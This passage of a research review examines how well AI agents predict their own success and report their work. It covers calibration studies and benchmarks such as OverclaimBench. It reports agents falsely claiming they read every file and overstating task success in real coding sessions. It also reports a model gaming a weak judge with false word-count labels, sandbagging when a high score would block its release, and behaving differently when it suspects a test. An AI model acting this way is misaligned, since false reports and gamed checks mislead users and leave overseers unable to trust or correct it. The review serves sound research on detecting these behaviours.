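| Weighted by three levels of confidence | 75.3% |
| Weighted by a score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

Suppose nine of the 16 answers are wrong, each scored 6, and seven are right, each scored 8. The wrong answer wins nine to seven if every vote counts equally, but the right one wins 56 to 54 if votes are weighted by score. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, weighting would change close votes from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and accuracy wouldn't rise by five points.

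The three levels probably helped less because the model varied its answers much less when choosing among them than when giving scores. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", in which many different internal states produce the same rating.

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Xia and colleagues that stated confidence hardly differs between right and wrong answers to the same question, because weighted voting depends on that difference. However, a small difference can decide a close vote, and the two studies used different models and questions. The three versions of the vote also used different prompts, so asking for a score may have improved the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the request for confidence didn't change their open models' accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely, but they didn't report the same check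 for gpt-4.1-nano.

They also didn't test whether irrelevant wording shifts that model's scores. All 16 answers come from the same prompt, so the wording couldn't be correlated with which answers are right, and a shift would make the scores misleading in that way only if it raised those of wrong answers more. Even an equal shift could reduce the benefit of using the scores. If a word of praise in the prompt added 2 points to every score in the example, the wrong answer would win by 72 to 70. If it raised every score to 9, the result would be the same as an ordinary majority vote.

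## How well do agents predict whether they will succeed?

The small model in the voting experiment rated short answers it had just written. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug needs a harder prediction, about whether many steps of reading, editing and testing will produce a working fix. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected such predictions for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt succeeds if the code passes the task's tests.

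### A second copy as the judge

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the predictions came from a separate instance of the agent's model, not from the agent that did the work. This judge could read and search the code but not change it. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the code. During the work, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

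The judge is separate from the working agent but has the same abilities, so its estimate before the work is a report of the model's competence on that task. But the judge has no access to the working agent's internal activity, so it couldn't report any trace of a fault that was present there but never reached the text. Its estimate after the work is therefore closer to a code review than to a self-report, and if that estimate is inaccurate, this doesn't show that the working agent's would have been as inaccurate if asked directly.

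| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before (95% interval) | AUROC after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Comparing their predictions didn't help much either. Before starting, the three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

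The evidence is less clear on how well the estimates distinguish successes from failures. Each model had between 22 and 35 successes, so the intervals are wide, and GPT's estimates after the work could be anywhere from useless to moderately good. For every model, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the judge had less information, but these differences could also be due to chance.

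If the pattern is real, a likely reason is that the judge becomes more confident when a patch looks plausible. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the judge put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal browser setting without being able to look it up. After reading the patch, the judge found the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The judge had correctly identified the risk, but it could not tell from the patch whether the agent had got the name right.

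The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. This brought it much closer to the actual success rate of 27%, but its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successful runs from failed ones, fell from 0.62 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a larger drop was, if anything, a weak sign of success.

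Gemini's judge, by contrast, had become better at telling successes from failures three quarters of the way through (its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64), but its average estimate was still 45 points too high.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the judge to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps in the finished patch before giving an estimate. This lowered the average estimate to about 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. In one task, the agent had to make the online catalogue OpenLibrary return a missing identifier. The ordinary judge gave the agent's one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding judge traced the code further, correctly saw that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

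Lowering an overconfident model's estimates will improve its calibration, even if the judge has found nothing. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | p | AUROC, ordinary request | AUROC, bug-finding request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
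| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The request lowered GPT's estimates by similar amounts for good and bad patches. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad patches, as expected if the search found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. Unlike the toaster remark in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this request is relevant to the task because it changes how the judge works, but it did not make GPT's estimates more informative.

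### What recalibration can and can't do

GPT's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 under the bug-finding request. A simple calculation did far better. Platt scaling takes a record of past estimates and outcomes and fits a curve that turns each estimate s into a corrected probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The numbers a and b come from the fit. Applying this method to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration.

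As long as a is positive, higher estimates get higher corrected probabilities, so the order of the tasks and the AUROC stay the same. GPT's corrected estimates still ranked a working patch above a failed one only about 58% of the time. If the estimates had contained no information, the best fit would have set a to zero and given every patch 35%. Like the 50% that the invented agent always stated, that estimate would be well calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish working patches from failed ones.

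Combining estimates can improve discrimination while making calibration worse. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the AUROC rose to 0.68, the highest of any method they tried with GPT, but the ECE was 0.44. Someone with a record of outcomes should prefer these estimates despite their poor calibration, because Platt scaling could correct their level. However, the study compared several methods on only 100 tasks, so this one may have scored highest by chance.

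Better discrimination requires information that the original score lacks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) looked for it inside three small open coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. For the DeepSeek model's Python tasks, a recalibrated score based on output probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. A probe on the model's internal activity at the end of each action had a worse ECE of 0.040 but a better AUROC of 0.78.

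The better of two methods that read the models' internal activity had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task type. Mammen and colleagues trained their probes on outcomes and didn't compare the probes with stated confidence. The results therefore show that the models' activity contains information about success, but not whether the models could have reported it.

### Asking the agent that does the work

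In the simplest experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this. The Claude family was the only one in which more capable models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two kinds of problem apart.

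A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of programming jobs, one after another, and could accept or decline each. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could do half of the jobs, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. It could see its earlier jobs and their results, and its instructions included a warning that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

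No model fully corrected its estimates. After failing on about half of the jobs it had seen, each still predicted that it would succeed on more than half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn to decline more jobs, and by the fifth offer it accepted about half, as a perfect predictor would. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and earned roughly nothing.

This is possible because profit depends on which jobs a model accepts. If it accepts a share h of the jobs it can do and a share f of those it can't, then

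average profit per offer = $0.50 × (h − f)

A model that accepts 95% of the feasible jobs and 85% of the others earns 5 cents per offer. If it ranked the jobs the same way but used a stricter cut-off, it might accept 62% and 38% and earn 12 cents. If it couldn't tell the jobs apart at all, h would equal f and it would earn nothing at any cut-off. Correcting overconfidence therefore raises earnings only when the model can already tell the jobs apart to some degree. The experiment made this easier than usual, because it used only problems that all the original models had solved or all had failed.

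In a longer test, ten models worked through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first step.

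The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted solution. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others in calibration or discrimination.

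Claude's confidence rose in this experiment and fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. The two experiments used different versions of Claude and different tasks. In one, the model giving the estimate was also doing the work, while in the other it was reading another agent's unfinished record, with a prompt that asked about "signs of confusion". Nobody seems to have compared estimates from the working agent and a separate judge on the same runs, which would show whether the working agent has information that the judge lacks.

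### When the answer can be checked

On some tasks, agents can tell their successes from their failures much better than this. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters searched the web for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85, and it was at least 0.74 for every combination of model and question set. The average was only about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

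For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. As it tried one kind of search after another, its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. At the next step it found Francis L. Bartels, and over the following steps its confidence rose to 95%, which was justified. The 55% may have fairly described how the search was going, but it was a poor forecast because the agent was about to find a better lead. Such changes of direction were common. In one question set, 87% of runs included at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run.

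Li and colleagues recommend using an agent's confidence at the end of an attempt to decide whether to start again. In their tests, this worked better than intervening partway through.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 0.85 here and 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches. An agent that has found a candidate answer can check it against every clue in the question, while a patch can look right and still fail a test that the judge can't run. But the agents here were also rating their own work in progress, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the tasks from the benefit of asking the working agent.

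### Training confidence on outcomes

Most models learn to state confidence without finding out how their long tasks ended. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on exactly that. The agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5 7B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and stated its confidence of eventual success with every action. It attempted each task six times. Once an attempt had succeeded (Y = 1) or failed (Y = 0), every confidence c that the agent had stated along the way earned a reward:

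reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the real chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. When the chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average and one that states 90% earns 0.43, so overconfidence doesn't pay. Hathidara tested four versions of this reward, each with a small extra term that affected how spread out the confidence scores were, and a control that rewarded only the correct format.

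| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Average confidence | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8.2–16.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The large improvement in ECE came mostly from the agent learning to state low probabilities. It learned this because failed attempts take more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Platt scaling could have produced much of the same improvement without training the agent. The rise in AUROC is smaller, but recalibration couldn't have produced it.

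That rise came mainly from the trained agent recognising earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. Hathidara found no detectable improvement in distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, although only 7 to 13 tasks allowed a before-and-after comparison. The training therefore improved the agent's report of its competence on a type of task more clearly than its report of how the current attempt was going. The agent's reports would help someone decide which tasks to assign to it, but not which of six attempts to keep.

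Hathidara also reports much larger gains from training on recorded runs. In the shopping simulation WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, though that result is based on only about 20 successes. In two of the three games tested this way, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did.

There is little evidence that the skill carries over to new settings. Hathidara describes a second game, TextWorld, as a transfer, but trained the agent again in that game. Testing an agent trained in one game on another would be a better check of transfer. In TextWorld, the agent got better at telling successful from failed attempts in the first three steps (AUROC up by 0.07, interval 0.01 to 0.13), but a comparison with the format-only control didn't show that the confidence reward caused this. A live test in WebShop produced too few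 successes to be useful. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the interval for the change includes zero.

### Models from mid-2026 onwards

There appear to be no published AUROC figures for how well the newest commercial agents predict their success on long tasks. The closest results come from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how agents manage their time. These results concern predictions of how long a job will take rather than whether it will succeed. In a preliminary experiment, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without seeing its source code. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to overestimate how long the job would take.

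Opus 5 scored 96.8% on its first attempt at these tasks, and a model with that score can overestimate its success rate by at most 3.2 points. If someone does test the newest agents' predictions of success, the agents may look less overconfident simply because they have got better at the tasks.

The time forecasts also show that a model's predictions can match its results by coincidence. Before starting work, two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both tended to predict that rebuilding a program would take around an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85 on average, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. But the two models were about equally bad at telling long jobs from short ones. When one job took 16 times as long as another, Opus 4.8 typically predicted that it would take only about twice as long, and GPT-5.5 predicted about 1.7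 times as long.

More information didn't make these forecasts consistently more accurate for either of the newer models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko first gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the task description, then added the program's documentation and finally a working environment where they could try things out. Sol's forecasts, which already tended to be too long, became even longer.

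## How accurately do agents report the work they have done?

An agent's report of completed work, such as "I read all 240 files", is easier to check than a prediction of success, which nobody can score until the work is over, or a rating of strain, which outsiders may never be able to check. An agent can read a file only through a tool call, so a log of those calls shows which files it read. The agent doesn't need access to its internal state to report this correctly, because the calls and their results have passed through its context. With the strain ratings, it was unclear whether the report was wrong or the wording had changed the state. That ambiguity doesn't arise here, because wording can't change which files an agent has already opened.

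A log can't confirm or refute every claim about work, though. For the checkout fix, it would show whether the agent changed the code and ran the tests, but not whether the fix works in a case nobody tried.

### Five jobs with a lot of reading

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of how often agents claim more than their logs show. In each of its five scenarios, an agent must review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The files contain planted defects that a careful reviewer should report.

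| Scenario | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

All five jobs were feasible, because even the largest set of files would fill only 76% of the commercial models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to cheat.

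Smyth and colleagues ran eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line programs and four open models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model ran each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios about code. This left 1,140 runs.

The rule for what counts as reading is lenient. An agent has "touched" a file once a tool result includes a single line that appears in no other file. A search hit is enough, but a file name isn't. Reading by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) also counts. An agent that read only one such line from every file would pass.

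When a run left files untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and saved report, along with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, and classified the agent as admitting the gap, not mentioning it or falsely claiming to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues repeated this eight times for each of the 774 incomplete runs, and the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had made a false claim or just not mentioned the gap. The judge was consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistake, and having the list of missed files may have affected how it interpreted ambiguous sentences.

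### What a claim of completeness is worth

Agents touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they admitted the gap in 152, didn't mention it in 213, and falsely claimed full coverage in 409. In the worst of the published examples, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all "in full".

The judge didn't classify the complete runs, so the number that included a claim of completeness is unknown. If all 366 did, 47% of the 775 claims would be true. Reading "I read everything" should therefore raise the estimated chance of a complete review from 32% to no more than 47%. Agents made the claim in 53% of incomplete runs, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.9 (100% divided by 53%).

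The true figure is probably lower, because some complete reviews didn't include the claim. In the security audit, GPT-5.6 Luna read every line of all 100 files and described its work as a static review "covering" a list of areas. GPT-5.6 Terra described its audit in nearly the same way after touching 75 files. A reader couldn't tell from the descriptions which agent had skipped a quarter of the files.

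Agents read every distinctive line in only 220 runs (19.3%). Under the stricter standard that "read in full" means every line, at most 220 of the 629 claims (35%) were true.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted gap | Left gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed full coverage | Highest possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
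| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
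| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

Grok's claims may be the most trustworthy, mainly because it made few of them. In more than half of its runs, it left a gap in its work and didn't mention it. When Opus 5 left a gap, it always either admitted it or falsely claimed there was none. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made them unusually hard for that model.

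These percentages depend heavily on how often agents finish the reading. The researchers chose large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. On a job that agents complete nine times out of ten, a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 would be true about 94% of the time, but the agents' record alone would justify 90% confidence.

### What an admission is worth

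All 152 admissions were true because the judge looked for admissions only in incomplete runs. Agents may also have admitted to gaps in complete runs, where they touched every file, so the likelihood ratio of an admission is unknown. It is probably much higher than that of a claim of completeness, since an agent has little reason to invent a gap. If 5% of the 366 complete runs contained a false admission, about 89% of admissions would still be true. Some admissions in complete runs would also be accurate, because agents left some lines unread in 146 of those runs.

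Readers can also use an agent's admissions to decide what to do next. In one proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. Its log shows that it had opened all 74. A reader could have another agent go through the 113, but would have had no reason to do so if Opus 5 had falsely claimed that the review was complete.

When agents left a review incomplete, they admitted it in only one in five runs, so a report that admits no gap is weak evidence that the review is complete. It raises the chance of a complete review from 32% to at most 37%.

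### Missed defects

Someone who asks for a security audit cares more about the defects than about the number of files. Smyth and colleagues checked each run for every defect planted in its scenario and counted how many the agents missed.

| Type of run | Defects missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32% |
| Left gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 | 42% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 | 58% |
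| Admitted gap | 367 of 478 | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. In one release check, Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 files and that this was "not a sample". It had opened 175, and the one defect it missed was in a file it hadn't opened. The ratio pools scenarios whose defects differ in difficulty, so part of it may arise because agents overclaimed more often in scenarios with harder defects. But skipped reading clearly matters, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't.

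The table also shows that an agent's claim of completeness is weak evidence about the result. Agents missed about 50% of the defects across all runs, and those that claimed completeness missed 46%, assuming every complete run included the claim.

Agents also make false claims about checking files they have read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recalled the standard argument rather than examined the one in the file. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. OverclaimBench would not count this as an overclaim, because the model had opened the file.

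### Delegating the reading

Subagents can divide a large set of files between them, which should make incomplete reading less common. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models, in 600 runs without subagents and 600 where the models had to use them.

| Outcome | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted gap | 66 | 12 |
| Left gap unmentioned | 69 | 85 |
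| Falsely claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegating to subagents improved the work and made false claims less common. If every complete run included a claim of completeness, 55% of such claims would be true without subagents and 81% with them. Most of that improvement comes from the larger number of complete runs. The claims themselves became only slightly stronger evidence of completeness, with the highest possible likelihood ratio rising from about 1.7 to 2.0.

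When a review with subagents was incomplete, agents hid or denied the gap in their reports 94% of the time, compared with 81% without subagents. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already close to 100%. One possible reason is that the main agent relies on its subagents' reports and doesn't know what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They didn't test whether this caused the missing admissions, and the reviews that remain incomplete after delegation may also differ from other reviews.

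### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench measures one kind of claim, using jobs designed to tempt agents into making it. Yang and colleagues instead chose sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session and compared its claims with the log of the preceding work. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

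"Unfaithful" claims here include false ones and ones that went beyond what the log established, even if those may have turned out to be true. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because it lacked a test. When they couldn't settle a claim from the log, they left it unresolved but kept the report in the total, so the share counted as unfaithful might be higher with better records.

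Sampling error alone could move the figure by about 4.5 points either way, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. Because they took one report per session, each report from a short session was more likely to be chosen than one from a long session. The sample also includes only developers who agreed to publish their logs, and it may be missing sessions whose work they abandoned, which could include some of the worst reports.

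For a separate analysis of what goes wrong, they used cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could assign 339 such claims to four categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported 14 |
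| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without having isolated it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check was for the old one |

(Some claims fall into more than one category.)

Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the tests passed and the agent pushed a branch, but neither showed that the requested change was in place. The misattributed health check was also a real result. An agent's log can therefore support every step the agent describes without supporting its conclusion.

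Cases in which an agent admits a misreport when challenged are a good basis for a taxonomy because the challenge identifies the disputed sentence and the admission is a first sign that something was wrong with it. But an admission is itself a self-report, and an agent may concede a point on which it was right. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each claim with the log and left out 56 of the original 395 because there wasn't enough evidence in the log to settle them.

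The same cases can't show how common unfaithful claims are, because the collection includes only cases that contain one and has no accurate reports for comparison. It also leaves out errors that no user noticed, which probably affects the shares in the table. A user who restarts a server and gets the same error will object, but one who reads a wrong explanation of a bug that is now gone has little reason to. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims. Smyth and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems identified in 20,574 coding sessions, but this doesn't show what share of reports were inaccurate either.

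After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. They include finishing the work that the agent had claimed was done, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report.

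Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Part of the difference must come from the software still not working, which is frustrating whatever the agent wrote about it.

### Finding unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the log of the work that preceded it. It picks out the claims that can be checked, looks for the four kinds of problem and quotes the evidence for each verdict. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

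They tested both on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports. The published error rates imply that 484 of these claims, or about 21%, were unfaithful.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 39 |
| One-line request | 289 | 78 | 14 |

A flag from FaithDetector raises the chance that a claim is unfaithful from 21% to 91%, and the lack of a flag lowers it to 3%. Even the one-line request gives much stronger evidence than an agent's claim to have read everything, although the two were measured on different kinds of claim from different jobs.

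In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the simpler request didn't. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked at the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

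These results may overstate the detector's accuracy. The test excludes claims that couldn't be checked conclusively against the log, which are probably the hardest to judge. The researchers who defined the categories also annotated the reports, and they acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share errors. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories themselves helped, because FaithDetector's procedure was also more structured than the simple request.

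### What developers measure

AI companies have begun to test their own models for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Readers would need to know how many of the tested runs were incomplete to compare such scores with OverclaimBench, because a model that finishes every job can't falsely claim to have finished, regardless of how it would report a failure.

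OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure covers misbehaviour in general, so overclaiming could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all. OpenAI also reports that Astra's misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect than Sol's (it has lower "monitorability"), so some of the drop in flags may reflect cases that the monitor missed.

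Results on other forms of honesty can't substitute for results on how accurately agents report their work. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models, because it more often asserts things it knows to be false when a system prompt instructs it to. OverclaimBench didn't include instructions to say anything false, so a model could do badly on one test and well on the other.

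Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found awareness of being tested connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The same uncertainty affects OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues point out that their rates are a lower bound if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, but they didn't test whether agents do.

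### Training agents to report honestly

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes much of the overclaiming. Reading 519 files takes much more work than claiming to have read them. If the grader sees only a convincing summary, the false claim earns the same reward as the real work, and an honest report of a gap may earn less. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and that it responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

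The GPT-5.6 models, released after that training began, falsely claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and hid or denied the gap in 94%. We can't tell from this whether the training had an effect, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare. But teaching an agent to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

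OpenAI has also tried asking for honesty separately from the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model first gives its answer and then writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether its answer did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task and can earn another for admitting that it cheated.

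Barak and colleagues argue that a model can usually earn the reward for its confession more easily by being honest than by trying to fool the second judge as well. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession may also fool the judge 50% of the time, but if the judge accepts an honest admission 80% of the time, admitting the trick earns more. Such an admission should be easy to verify because the model can point to the line where it cheated.

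One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, for example alternating between 12 and 18. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge got worse at noticing violations as training went on. The same judge also graded the model's confessions about whether it had followed the rules, yet the share of correct confessions in cases where it had broken them rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model admitted that it had labelled its sentences with false word counts.

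Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after training on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. The model rarely confessed when it had done nothing wrong, either before or after training. When it had misbehaved, the untrained model often wrote that it was unsure, while the trained model was much more likely to name the requirement it had failed. This is the desired result, because it makes a confession stronger evidence of misbehaviour instead of just making confessions more common.

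The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model was warned that a high score would prevent its release. After training, it seemed to confess less often in this test, mostly because it admitted to wrong answers without saying why it gave them.

No published work appears to have tested confessions on long reviews like those in OverclaimBench. They should suit such reviews well, because the agent's log lists the files it opened, and a judge with access to the log could easily verify an admission. However, a confession about coverage would help only readers who see it, since the training doesn't reward honesty in the main report.

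Confessions are less reliable when the model is confused than when it has knowingly cheated, which limits their use against the errors Yang and colleagues found in real sessions. The agent that opened one proof out of 240 had the evidence against its claim in its own log. But the agent that reported a working database fix may not have known that its code discarded every instruction, and if so, it could not have confessed the error.

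## Do models' general descriptions of themselves match what they do?

Claims such as "I am concise" or "I am good at this kind of bug" describe how a model usually behaves, so they can't be checked against a single log the way "I read all 240 files" can. People may rely on these general claims when choosing a model or deciding which jobs to give it.

A self-description that matches a model's measured behaviour doesn't show self-knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gets 90% of law questions and 60% of physics questions right, while model B gets 85% and 50%. If both describe themselves as better at law than at physics, both are correct, but each description fits the other model equally well. The models may only have learned from their training text that AI models tend to do worse at physics.

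In the self-against-other test, researchers compare each model's description of itself with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of other models. The description shows self-knowledge only if it fits the model that gave it better than it fits the others.

A description that fails the test can still be evidence. If model A's description of itself lists physics as a weakness, a reader should expect more errors there, and will be right. But the description won't help the reader choose between A and B, and B could have given the same one.

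### Descriptions that fit other models equally well

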